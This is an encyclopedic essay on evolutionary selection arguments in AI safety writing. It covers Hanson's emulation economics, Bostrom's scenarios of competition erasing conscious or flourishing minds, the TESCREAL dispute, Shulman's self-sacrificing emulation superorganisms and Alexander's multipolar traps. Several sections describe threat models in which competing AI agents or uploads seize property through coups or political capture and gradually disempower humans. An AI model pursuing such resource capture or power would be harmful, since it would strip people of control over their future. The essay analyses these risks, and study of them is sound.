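# Evolutionary selection arguments in AI safety writing and earlier warnings about competing brain emulations

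## Brain emulations, competition and a dispute about what AI safety writers want

According to evolutionary selection arguments, if many AI systems compete, the ones that people and firms copy most will come to dominate, and nothing guarantees that those systems will be good for humanity. These arguments became prominent between 2023 and 2025 in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. They resemble older warnings about brain emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains. From the 1990s on, futurists asked what would happen if such copies had to compete for work, and several feared that the competition would remove whatever makes life worth living.

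The resemblance is relevant to a current dispute. Critics accuse AI safety writers of wanting digital beings to replace humanity. Defenders reply that these writers have long warned against such a future if competition shapes it. To judge that reply, readers need some knowledge of the emulation scenario and the economics behind it.

### What a brain emulation is

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gave the definition of brain emulation that researchers in the field still use. Engineers would scan the structure of one particular brain in fine detail and build a software model that, on suitable hardware, behaves much like the original. Writers also call this model an upload, or an em for short. The scanning methods that could supply enough detail today destroy the brain, because researchers fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice.

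A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes that leads to them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

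In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994), a former AI researcher who became an economist, argues that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. He compares this to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding its design, as long as she knows the language it uses, and for a brain the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells. Hanson therefore thought that emulations might arrive before anyone could write human-level AI from scratch. His forecast relies on that order of arrival, since employers would have less reason to hire emulated people once they could buy equally capable software of another kind. On the separate question of whether an emulation would feel anything, Hanson says only that it would act as if it did and that many people would believe it.

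In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom called brain emulation "only a theoretical technology", and it still is one. Zanichelli and colleagues report a lot of progress since then. Researchers have reconstructed the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, and the cost of tracing one neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 in the original roundworm project to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But no method can yet record the individual signals of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once, and the simulations that approach the size of a human brain rely on simplified biology. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Economic arguments about emulation therefore rest on assumptions, with no real cases to test them against.

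### Why cheap copying lowers wages

Raising and training a human lawyer takes about twenty-five years, but a fully trained emulated lawyer could be copied as soon as a factory had built the hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense, and that even a small chance of it justified study. In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines training one emulation for a job and then making a million copies.

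Hanson's 1994 essay shows how this would affect pay. Suppose that an emulated contract lawyer doesn't care whether more people like her exist, and that someone offers to pay for a copy. She might agree if she expects the copy to have a life worth living, which requires that a lawyer's wages, plus any wealth the copy starts with, cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even start in debt, borrowing the price of its own hardware and repaying the loan from its earnings. There is therefore a reason to make more copies as long as the going wage exceeds the minimum plus the cost of the loan. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage slightly.

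Hanson argues that little would change even if most emulated lawyers found this reasoning repellent and refused to copy themselves. If a few were willing and could not conspire to keep wages up, the wage for the whole trade would fall close to the lowest that any one of them would accept. Many human lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large share of the remaining lawyers would be copies of one person. Trades in which no emulation had experience would change more slowly, because lenders would first have to finance the training. Hanson allows for some limits. Emulations without good bodies would be poor janitors, for example, and a million near-identical workers might do badly at work that calls for fresh ideas.

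This process tends towards *Malthusian competition*, in which population grows faster than output until income is only just enough to survive on. It is named after the political economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), who argued that higher pay would lead workers to raise more surviving children, whose labour would then drive pay back down. Average income has nevertheless risen enormously over the last two centuries. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, attributes this to two limits on population growth: most people want fewer children than they could support, and human beings reproduce slowly. Copying would remove the second limit at once. The first would also disappear, because emulations that wanted many copies would soon outnumber the rest.

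A worked example, using illustrative numbers rather than forecasts, shows how fast income per head could fall. If the population of emulations doubles every month and the economy's output doubles every year, then after twelve months 2¹² = 4,096 times as many workers share twice the output. Income per head is then 2/4,096, or 1/2,048, of what it was. Someone who earned $100,000 a year at the start would be earning about $49 a year by the end.

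In practice, income would stop falling once it only just covered an emulation's computing hardware and power. If those cost one hundredth of the starting income, income would reach that limit a little after the seventh month, and from then on the population could grow only as fast as output. The result depends on how much faster the population grows than output. If output also doubled every month, income per head would stay constant, and in *The Age of Em* Hanson suggests that an emulation economy might double every few weeks. But rapid growth gives only weak protection because, as in the lawyer's case, any wage above the cost of running an emulation is a reason to make more copies.

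Bostrom adds that unless someone limited copying, a welfare scheme that promised every emulation a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt. Settling space would not help for long either, because even expansion in all directions at the speed of light would add resources much more slowly than unchecked copying would add emulations.

Income might also stop falling earlier if emulations refused to be copied into poverty. Hanson took this possibility seriously but thought natural selection would remove it. Natural selection is the process by which variants that get copied more often come to make up more of a population, whether or not anyone intends it. The few emulations who valued life even when it was hard, and who would work for the least, would leave the most copies, and investors who wanted their loans repaid would seek them out. Hanson expected emulations to give up any consumption that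 did not raise their productivity enough to cover its cost. He did not expect them to become as poor as possible, because a lineage that copied itself recklessly would also lose out over time.

Hanson nevertheless recommended that societies accept emulations, or at worst tax them and compensate the losers. He thought delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal. Total wealth can rise while wages fall, and in the example above the economy still doubled. People who owned shares in the firms that lent to emulations could stop working and grow richer. This optimistic outcome depends on ordinary people owning capital before their labour loses its value, and he conceded that many might not manage this and that politics might not correct it. Ten years later, Bostrom used much of the same economics to warn that competition among uploaded minds might eliminate everything people care about.

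### The TESCREAL charge

The dispute about motives goes back to the word TESCREAL. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined it in 2023, according to *TESCREAL*, a web page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. The letters stand for Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and Longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology. Extropians and cosmists also hope to settle space and create new kinds of mind. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. "Rationalism" here means the community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the website LessWrong to help people reason better. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among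 the most important considerations in ethics.

Torres argues in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that these movements are really one. They grew out of each other from the late 1980s on, and many of the same people shaped several of them. Torres describes their common aim as a "post-human" civilisation among the stars with trillions of inhabitants, many of them digital people in simulated worlds. Superintelligent AI would be the most direct way to achieve this. The "doomers" who fear AI and the "accelerationists" who want it quickly share this aim but disagree about how dangerous it is to pursue it.

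Torres holds that longtermists pioneered AI safety because a safe artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broadly human or greater abilities, would make the digital future much more likely. Torres cites Bostrom's estimate that at least 10⁵⁸ digital people could one day exist. On this reasoning, the worst thing about an AI catastrophe would be that all those future people never came into being, and the deaths of eight billion living people would count for less. According to DAIR's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres's joint paper also argues that the drive towards general AI has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that its builders use the language of "safety" to escape accountability. The history of arguments about competition bears on the claim about goals, but this further accusation depends on a different kind of evidence.

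One reply, Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, attacks the label itself, though it grants that the label picks out something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet they share many assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats both take liberal democracy for granted. Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who joins it. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about advanced AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. This is a good argument against the idea of a single creed, but a weaker defense of the leading figures, because Brennan says Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars.

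The other reply is that AI safety writers have repeatedly described versions of a digital posthuman future as disasters, which would be odd if they simply wanted one. Bostrom did so in 2004. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems over humans, and by 2025 others were warning of gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people throughout society.

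### The consistent-opposition claim

The reply from the record can be tested if it is stated exactly, as the *consistent-opposition claim*: AI safety writers, over time and across authors, treat competitive posthuman outcomes as something to prevent. A *competitive posthuman outcome* is a future in which unrestrained competition among non-biological agents, whether emulations or any other kind of AI system, decides what exists and who holds resources.

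Warnings from a single decade would not establish that claim, and neither would a long series of warnings from Bostrom alone. The writers must also have warned against the outcome, not just described or regretted it. Hanson's essay described the collapse of wages and the selection of values in more detail than most of those who later worried about them. If every account of the scenario counted as a warning against it, his would too, even though he ended by encouraging researchers to speed up the technology.

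"Opposition" is ambiguous here, because writers can object to quite different features of the same future. Some object to the competition because no one controls it and it rewards whatever spreads. They could be content with a world full of emulations if law or agreement kept wages and ways of life above the Malthusian subsistence level.

One objection to replacing humans is about who survives and who holds power. Someone who makes this objection would reject a peaceful, prosperous world of happy emulations if biological humans had died out or lost all power. They would consider a careful, unanimous plan to hand over the world as bad as a scramble for it.

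Someone could also object to digital minds as such. That person would not want even a few hundred emulations living on good salaries in a society that humans govern.

In his paper, Bostrom describes a future society of great wealth and intelligence in which no one is conscious. He says this would be a catastrophe because no being whose welfare matters would exist, not because machines had replaced biological humans. Whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon seems to him to make no fundamental moral difference. His warning is therefore good evidence that he opposes competition, but no evidence that he opposes replacement or digital minds.

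The critics' charge, however, is mostly about replacement and digital minds. Torres could accept that Bostrom fears a posthuman future ruined by competition and still point out that Bostrom would welcome a better-run one. To answer that charge, a defender would have to find AI safety writers who object to humanity losing its place even when competition isn't the cause.

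## How competition among uploaded minds could remove what people value

### Hanson's model of an economy of copies

Hanson's 1994 essay describes two limits that could stop copying from driving wages down further. Wages reach a values limit when almost no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making at the current wage. They reach a subsistence limit when emulations want more copies but cannot support them, because cutting a worker's living expenses any further would reduce her output so much that her wage would not cover even the lower expenses.

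If emulations had today's values, the limit set by those values would come first, but Hanson expected selection to remove it because the emulations willing to work for the least would leave the most copies. The change could be quick, because a copy inherits its original's values far more faithfully than a child inherits a parent's.

Attitudes to death would change too. An emulation might have the chance to copy itself for a venture that could pay off hugely but would probably fail, leaving the copy without money or hardware. Some emulations would refuse because they would see this as dying. Others would think it no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. Hanson expected selection to favour the more relaxed attitude. He also expected few children, because a child would cost far more than another copy of a trained adult and would rarely bring enough fresh thinking to make up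 the difference. The wish for children might, however, be the hardest value to change.

Hanson gave the model more detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that emulations are cheap, that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks, that other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He estimates that by the time emulations of a thousand people are competing for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks exist, almost all wages will have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an emulation's hardware and utilities. Copies of the thousand most productive people would earn most of the wages and work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Copies created at the start of a workday that end or retire by its close would do most of the work.

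In his *Book Review* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander works through some consequences of the book's scenario. A hospital could save an emulated surgeon after one good night's sleep, run a copy until it tired, then delete that copy and start another from the saved version. Retirement could be very cheap. Suppose an emulation has saved $10 and running it at normal speed costs $100 a year. At a thousandth of normal speed it would cost ten cents a year, which 1 percent interest on the $10 would cover. The retiree could go on indefinitely, but it would live through only about one week every twenty years.

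Hanson calls these workers poor, but they need not suffer hunger, pain or exhaustion, and they could spend their free time in very comfortable virtual surroundings. But they would have little free time and little freedom to live in ways no employer would pay for.

The wage result doesn't depend entirely on brain emulation. In a chapter for a conference volume on the economics of transformative AI, the economist Pascual Restrepo finds that, as computing power grows, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to reproduce human work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Hanson, by contrast, expects wages' share to rise. They seem to differ mainly over who counts as a worker, since emulations earn wages and ordinary software does not.

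According to Hanson, strong worldwide limits on copying could keep wages up, but they would require surveillance that is hard to manage. In the paper he drafted in 2001 and published in 2004, Bostrom had already considered what would happen to the things people value if nobody imposed any limits.

### Two futures in which complexity grows and value disappears

In the paper, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after Dr Pangloss, the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. People who hold this view point out that evolution led from unconscious organisms to minds, language and reason, and that cultural and technological change has since brought longer lives and greater wealth. They infer that biological, cultural and technological evolution will probably keep producing good results.

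One objection is that the record of progress may be luck. Suppose that on 99.9 percent of the planets where life began, it died out before anyone evolved who could ask whether progress was likely. Everyone who could ask would live on one of the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken record of progress, as humans do. The record would look the same whether progress was likely or very unlikely, so we can't use it to tell which it was.

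Bostrom bases the paper on a different objection, that progress might stop even if it had been nearly inevitable so far. He leaves aside both sudden disasters, such as nuclear war, and futures in which life becomes simpler. In both of his scenarios, technology and organisation keep getting more complex while the things people care about disappear.

In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, researchers learn to split uploaded minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so standards spread. An upload who needs arithmetic only for her accounts can buy time on a specialist arithmetic module. She can also hire a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that scans her goals and manages her affairs. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, and Bostrom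 compares them to people who enjoy growing their own vegetables or knitting their own cardigans. They are less efficient, so uploads who outsource more would displace them over time. An upload might not feel that any single purchase was much of a loss, but after enough of them little of her original mind would be left.

Bostrom argues by analogy that competition might also leave no one conscious. Companies and nation states are complex and have people as their parts, but most of us think they have no feelings of their own and value them only for what they do for people. At a smaller scale, nobody thinks it wrong to delete a piece of code, or thinks that a surgeon who removes a small part of a brain to treat epilepsy has harmed that part. Things much larger or much smaller than a human mind might therefore do all the world's work without anyone whose life could go well or badly. Bostrom called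 such a society "a Disneyland with no children" in *Superintelligence* (2014).

These analogies show that complexity doesn't guarantee consciousness, but not that efficient combinations of modules would lack it, and Bostrom doesn't claim otherwise. He allows that the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind, for example if a mathematics module worked well only with the language module it was fitted to. But human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. He sees no strong reason to expect that they will still have a place once copying and fast links between minds are possible.

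In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers may well be conscious, but the activities people enjoy for their own sake, such as love, humour, sport, art and friendship, might no longer help anyone to compete. People are inclined towards these activities because they helped human ancestors compete. In a different economy, other activities could increase *fitness*, meaning how fast a type of mind spreads compared with its rivals, whether people copy it, imitate it or go on using it. Bostrom suggests that the fittest way of life might be non-stop drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

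Both outcomes are bad for reasons other than the disappearance of biological humans. Bostrom writes that the unconscious society would lack "even the right kind of machines". He uses the term *eudaemonic agents*, from the Greek word for flourishing, for those who keep both consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. The term covers uploads as well as people.

### Why present prosperity is weak evidence

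These futures can be hard to take seriously because most people today are far richer than their ancestors and have time to enjoy themselves. Bostrom replies that humans are in an *evolutionary disequilibrium*, meaning that their inclinations do not fit the conditions that now determine who has the most descendants. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to as many sperm banks as he could. Hardly anyone does, because people evolved a desire for sex and for raising children, which used to be enough, but not much desire for descendants as such.

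If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, people would probably evolve that desire, or a strong dislike of contraception. Culture could produce the change sooner. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, whose women have nine children on average. Uploads might double their numbers within days, so the change could happen almost immediately among them.

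This reply explains small families and rising incomes, but it can't explain dancing, jokes or parties, because people already did these things in the Stone Age. Biologists explain many of them as costly signals. The standard example is a peacock's tail. Only a healthy peacock can sustain one, so peahens have evolved to find it attractive. Someone might hope that play, art and perhaps even consciousness would survive among uploads because they too advertise hidden qualities.

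Bostrom grants that this is hard to rule out but gives three reasons to doubt it. First, many displays in nature attract mates, whereas uploads reproduce by copying. Second, uploads might have easier ways to prove their qualities, such as having an auditing firm inspect their minds directly. Professional lenders already give more weight to bank statements than to a borrower's Rolex. Third, extravagant displays can be worthless in themselves. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, chiefs competed by publicly destroying vast wealth. Competition might therefore preserve extravagant displays without preserving anything that people now value about music or humour.

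### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom describes two ways eudaemonic agents could lose a competition. They might lose their resources to fitter rivals until they died out, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth fell towards zero.

Eudaemonic agents could be very rich and growing richer even as their share of all wealth shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that they start with 99 percent of all wealth, and that their wealth grows by 2 percent a year after they pay for the art and leisure they enjoy. Their rivals start with 1 percent, spend nothing on art or leisure, and grow their wealth by 3 percent a year. After about 470 years the two groups own equal amounts. By then the eudaemonic agents are more than 10,000 times as rich as they were at the start,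 and nobody has stolen anything from them. After about 940 years their share is down to 1 percent. If both groups' wealth grew at these rates every month instead of every year, the two groups would own equal amounts in less than forty years.

Bostrom would call this a disaster even if the eudaemonic agents were never in danger, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more meaningful lives. That judgement depends on counting good lives that never come about as a loss. Someone who cares only about how well existing people and their descendants live could consider the same outcome a success. For that person, the case for intervening rests on the risk that eudaemonic agents die out, and Bostrom doubts they could keep their property for ever against fitter rivals.

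He also considers whether the fitter agents would deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but few people would call that a good result.

### Taxes, subsidies and the case for a singleton

Society could try to stop non-eudaemonic agents from arising, or it could change the conditions of success so that eudaemonic agents became fitter. Bostrom thinks prevention alone would fail. Uploads could eliminate random errors by checking each copy against the original before running it, but new kinds of character also appear when minds combine modules, add abilities or just grow and learn. A society that banned all this would stop developing. Some people alive today would also happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it gave them an advantage, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

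The remaining option is to change the conditions of success, as laws and customs already do. A government could ban outsourcing, but many jobs would then be done less efficiently. Bostrom prefers a tax on outsourcing and a subsidy for eudaemonic minds. Uploads would still outsource the tasks where the gain was largest, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic minds to thrive. In the example above, an annual tax of about 1 percent on the rivals' wealth would hold the shares steady even without a subsidy.

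The policy aims to maximise the resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep those resources from falling to zero. It could allow other kinds of agent to exist and even let robots that felt nothing own property. Eudaemonic agents might still be better off if the robots added enough to total wealth.

Bostrom gives three reasons to think that a free market would fail to support good lives without subsidies. The need for subsidies isn't obvious, because people who value leisure can spend their own money on it, and governments see no special need to tax investment to encourage consumption.

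The first concerns property, which powerful non-eudaemonic agents might seize from others, either openly in a coup or quietly by getting governments to pass laws in their favour. Each side could steal from the other, but he expects the more productive side to gain more. Even perfectly enforced property rights would not cover resources in space that nobody owns yet, which the most efficient colonisers would reach first.

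Values could also drift. Some eudaemonic agents will become non-eudaemonic, or have offspring who do, unless they live forever without changing their preferences or pass those preferences on undiluted to nearly all their descendants. At least as many agents would have to change in the opposite direction to offset this, and nothing in a market ensures that they will.

The last problem is free riding. If a million people want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, all of them benefit from a fund that protects such agents, even the people who never pay into it. Each person can see that one contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. The eudaemonic agents then disappear, although everyone would have preferred an arrangement in which every person paid.

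A single country could tax and subsidise its own agents, but it would grow more slowly than neighbours that did not. Selection would then act between countries instead of within them, and the country would eventually have to drop its policy or lose its influence. If its leaders foresaw this, they might drop the policy immediately, so competition could end the policy long before the country had lost any influence. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control selection. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could be less productive than possible without losing influence to a rival.

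His definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code so widely shared that it enforced itself. A singleton might interfere very little in most people's lives. Bostrom thinks a general war among uploads could also lead to a singleton, though he would rather reach one without war. Eudaemonic agents would be on different sides in such a war, and some might strike good deals with the winning coalition. If mind-scanning let the coalition's members commit themselves permanently, those agents would be safe afterward.

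Bostrom's case for a singleton applies only if competition by default leads to futures like his two scenarios, and he says there is no strong reason for or against that assumption. Even if it holds, he says, what anyone should support today is a separate question, because a singleton could allow an oppressive regime to become global and permanent. His objection to the Panglossian view is only that the evidence does not justify its confidence.

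### Does living well have to be a handicap?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that the common picture of a slide into cutthroat competition is "essentially mistaken", and that the future will probably be much more altruistic than the present. There is good reason to doubt that living well must be a competitive handicap. An agent who wants to fill the distant future with happy lives has as much reason as anyone else to work hard and expand quickly now. It can put off most of the enjoyment until it has secured the resources, and compete on nearly equal terms until then. Once such agents had put all the matter near them to its best use and sent ships towards the rest, they would have little left to work for and could enjoy themselves.

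This works only if the wish to enjoy things later survives the wait. Settling a galaxy might take many rounds of copying, and if keeping that wish slows growth at all, copies that have lost it gain a slight advantage each time. With a gap in growth rates of a hundredth of a percentage point instead of a full point, the rivals in the earlier example would still draw level after about 47,000 years, which is less time than light takes to cross the Milky Way. But a small tax could offset such a small disadvantage. The objection therefore doesn't remove Bostrom's problem, but it makes the problem look easier to solve, provided that someone can enforce the tax over such distances and periods.

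Alternatively, uploads might come to enjoy their work. Much of the tedium of modern jobs may come from a mismatch between those jobs and minds that evolved for other tasks. Employers would probably prefer workers who liked what they did, and a few tweaks might be enough to produce them. This is a good objection to the idea that an economy of uploads would be miserable, but it only partly answers Bostrom's concern. His examples of what gives human life meaning also include friendship, parenting and philosophy, and a mind that enjoyed tedious work might have none of them. Readers who think pleasure is all that makes a life good will find the objection much stronger.

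### Shulman on self-sacrificing copies

Selection might also remove the ordinary wish to stay alive. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, published the paper.

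People do their best work only some of the time. A group whose members did not mind deletion could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for an hour, then delete it and run a fresh copy on the same hardware. Shulman thought this might multiply output on short tasks several times. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best pupil as the model for the next generation and delete the others. Emulations who cared about survival would try to escape such treatment. But when wages barely cover hardware costs, even a modest productivity advantage would let the self-sacrificing groups outbid them for hardware, and emulations who depended on their wages could no longer afford to run.

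Some people may already be suitable candidates. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. People who think the person survives might not mind being replaced by a copy from the night before.

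Willingness to sacrifice oneself would also be an advantage in war. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its enemy with a surprise attack but would lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Individuals who each faced a 90 percent chance of death would dread this, but it would be close to routine for a superorganism that deletes and replaces its members every day, as long as it could use the captured resources to build new hardware.

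So far, this supports Bostrom's fear that competition would select minds very unlike those that people value. But Shulman also thought that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create. A government could staff its police, army and civil service with copies whose loyalty it had tested thoroughly, and replace each copy before its values could change. Two countries that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, regularly resetting them to an earlier saved version to erase any secrets they had learned. This would reduce the risk of unrestrained competition but increase the risk of a singleton with bad values. Competition might still give the emulations inhuman values before they set up a singleton. Shulman therefore suggested that people should carefully choose and test the first emulations for benevolence.

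Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that ordinary contracts, property rights and trade could bring most of the same gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree, before anyone created it, to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer support itself. He also pointed out that shared values become harder to maintain as groups get larger. Values are more uniform within a firm than within a nation, and copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, which nobody may know how to merge. A group that kept returning to one saved copy would lose much of that learning. He expected emulation to make organisations somewhat larger at most.

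This is a strong argument against a superorganism the size of a civilisation. It is a weaker argument that self-concern would survive, because Hanson's contracts also require emulations who accept their own end peacefully, and he concedes there would be some selection for them. The disagreement matters more for Bostrom's remedy, a singleton. If Hanson is right, emulations would have no easy route to one and would go on competing in large numbers. On Shulman's view, a singleton might come quite easily, but the emulations running it could be products of the competition it was supposed to prevent.

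### Whether only a singleton would do

Guive Assadi's *Will humanity choose its future?* (2025) considers a more general version of the problem, which he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His precedent is the rise of agriculture, which spread through competitive pressure without anyone deciding on it. He thinks a world government, strong coordination among many states or a strong advantage for defenders could each stop such pressure in principle, and that it is difficult to see what would stop it if all three were missing.

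A world government is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and sufficiently strong coordination among states would probably count as one too. A defensive advantage, by contrast, could let a small community with few resources hold out against much richer attackers and keep its festivals and long holidays without controlling what anyone else did. That would protect it from extinction but would not stop its share of the world's wealth from shrinking. Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control selection is therefore more convincing to readers who share his view that a shrinking share is itself a disaster.

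Enforcement might not have to be perfect. Governments tolerate some crime, and a world of uploads could perhaps let rule-breakers hold 1 or 2 percent of its resources and intervene only if their share grew. This would work if the rule-breakers had only a small advantage, because everyone else would have time to respond. But if uploading itself destroyed consciousness, this approach would fail, because the unconscious copies could multiply far faster than biological humans could react.

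Inspectors would also need access to nearly all software, and would have to understand it well enough that its owners couldn't mislead them. Past attempts at global coordination have had mixed results. Countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but have done much less well with carbon emissions and nuclear proliferation. Such agreements seem to succeed when governments agree on what they are protecting and can measure it easily, but there is no agreed way to tell whether software is conscious.

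## Multipolar traps: Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch"

In Bostrom's paper, a country that taxed outsourcing to protect good lives would grow more slowly than its neighbours and would eventually have to drop the tax. Scott Alexander thought that a great many of the world's problems work the same way. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he calls this a *multipolar trap*, in which each competitor must give up something they all value or lose to those who do. Once they have all given it up, they have lost what they valued and none of them is ahead.

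In ancient accounts, parents sacrificed their children to the god Moloch. The poet Allen Ginsberg used the name in *Howl* for the prisons, smokestacks and armies of modern civilisation. Alexander doesn't believe that anything is in charge. He talks about the system as if it were an agent to make it obvious how little it resembles one. An arrangement can last for years even if everyone in it hates it. Soon afterwards, a writer at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, said in a response titled *Moloch* that the institute might do some research on the idea.

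### The thousand fish farms

Alexander took one example from his earlier critique of libertarianism, which he republished as *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. But each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, they earn nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700.

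Then a farmer called Steve disconnects his filter. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, which leaves him with $999, while everyone else gets $699. The others notice and do the same. Each farmer gains $299 by disconnecting her own filter, however many farms are already polluting.

Once 300 farms have disconnected their filters, the polluters earn $700 a month, the same as when everyone used a filter, and the farmers who still use one earn $400. As more farms disconnect, even the polluters earn less than they did at the start. But none of them has a reason to reconnect, since doing so would cost them $299 a month, and eventually every farm pollutes and nobody makes any money.

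The farmers try signing a pact, but a farmer named Mike runs his farm without a filter anyway. The others see him earning $999, and the pact collapses. Disconnecting a filter saves a farmer $300 and causes $1,000 of damage, but he bears only $1 of that damage himself.

### Incentives and selection

In Alexander's general description of a trap, competitors who sacrifice a value prosper and those who refuse die out. In the fish-farm story, however, the same thousand farmers keep their farms throughout, and only their behavior changes.

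In his example of rats on an island, by contrast, food is plentiful at first and the rats spend their time composing works of art. Their numbers grow until there isn't enough to eat. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and this can happen without any of the remaining artists changing their minds.

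Incentives and selection are separate processes, though Alexander treats them as one. Incentives change how existing agents behave, while selection replaces agents who refuse with others who were already willing, or whose descendants are. Each can operate without the other. Suppose that in the fish-farm story no farmer ever changes her methods, whatever her neighbours earn, and children always run their farms as their parents did. Farms come up for sale when their owners retire. Steve's family has been saving $300 a month more than the others, or $36,000 over ten years, so his children can outbid other buyers, and later so can theirs. After enough sales, no farm on the lake has a filter, even though no farmer responded to an incentive and those who sold were still committed to their filters.

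The difference affects what can be done afterwards. In Alexander's version the farmers would still prefer a clean lake, and most would probably support anyone who offered to fine polluters, but in the other version the people who cared enough to use filters are gone. Bostrom's two scenarios are mainly about selection, which is why he feared that the wish for a better life might disappear along with that life. Incentives usually work faster than selection, although copying minds would remove most of selection's delay. Steve's neighbours could all disconnect their filters within a month, whereas his family would need generations to buy the lake.

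Selection can even produce a result that is against the interests of everyone involved. Alexander lists cancer among his traps, because cells that put their resources into copying themselves outgrow the others until the body dies. The blogger Artir objected in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, written around the end of 2015, that a cell that understood its situation would have no reason to turn cancerous, because it would die with the body. This is true, so cancer isn't an incentive problem, but it still spreads because faster-dividing cells leave more descendants.

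Both mechanisms are often present. Alexander imagines a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more but faces cheaper rivals. If he refuses to cut wages, he will go bankrupt, and that threat makes him cut them.

### Why competition has not already ruined everything

Most people today live far above subsistence, so something must be holding these traps back. Alexander suggests four things.

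One limit on these traps is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first creatures to find it have more food than they can eat, until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks humanity is in a similar period, which Hanson calls the "dream time", when people can spend their days on music or philosophy without losing everything to rivals who don't.

Physical limits help too. A slaveowner who denied his slaves food and sleep would get less work out of them. A woman can have only about one baby every nine months, so even a sect that tells its members to have as many children as possible grows fairly slowly.

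Competitors also have to please people. Alexander's example is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that sells to Americans. Even under fierce competition, it can't let the coffee get too bad or Americans will stop buying it, and it can't treat its workers too badly or they will leave. Similarly, politicians need votes.

The last restraint is coordination, by which Alexander means an agreement and some way of enforcing it. A government can make fish farms use filters. Students can enforce honesty without a government by shunning classmates who cheat.

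Alexander expects technology to weaken all four. The plantation might discover a pesticide that raises its yield and makes its customers ill without their knowing why. Someone might invent a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply than a person. Once robots can do every job for less money than people, no one has a reason to employ people. Without wages or a very generous welfare system, people can't be customers either, so firms competing for profit no longer need to please them. Better propaganda could also let politicians win votes without governing well.

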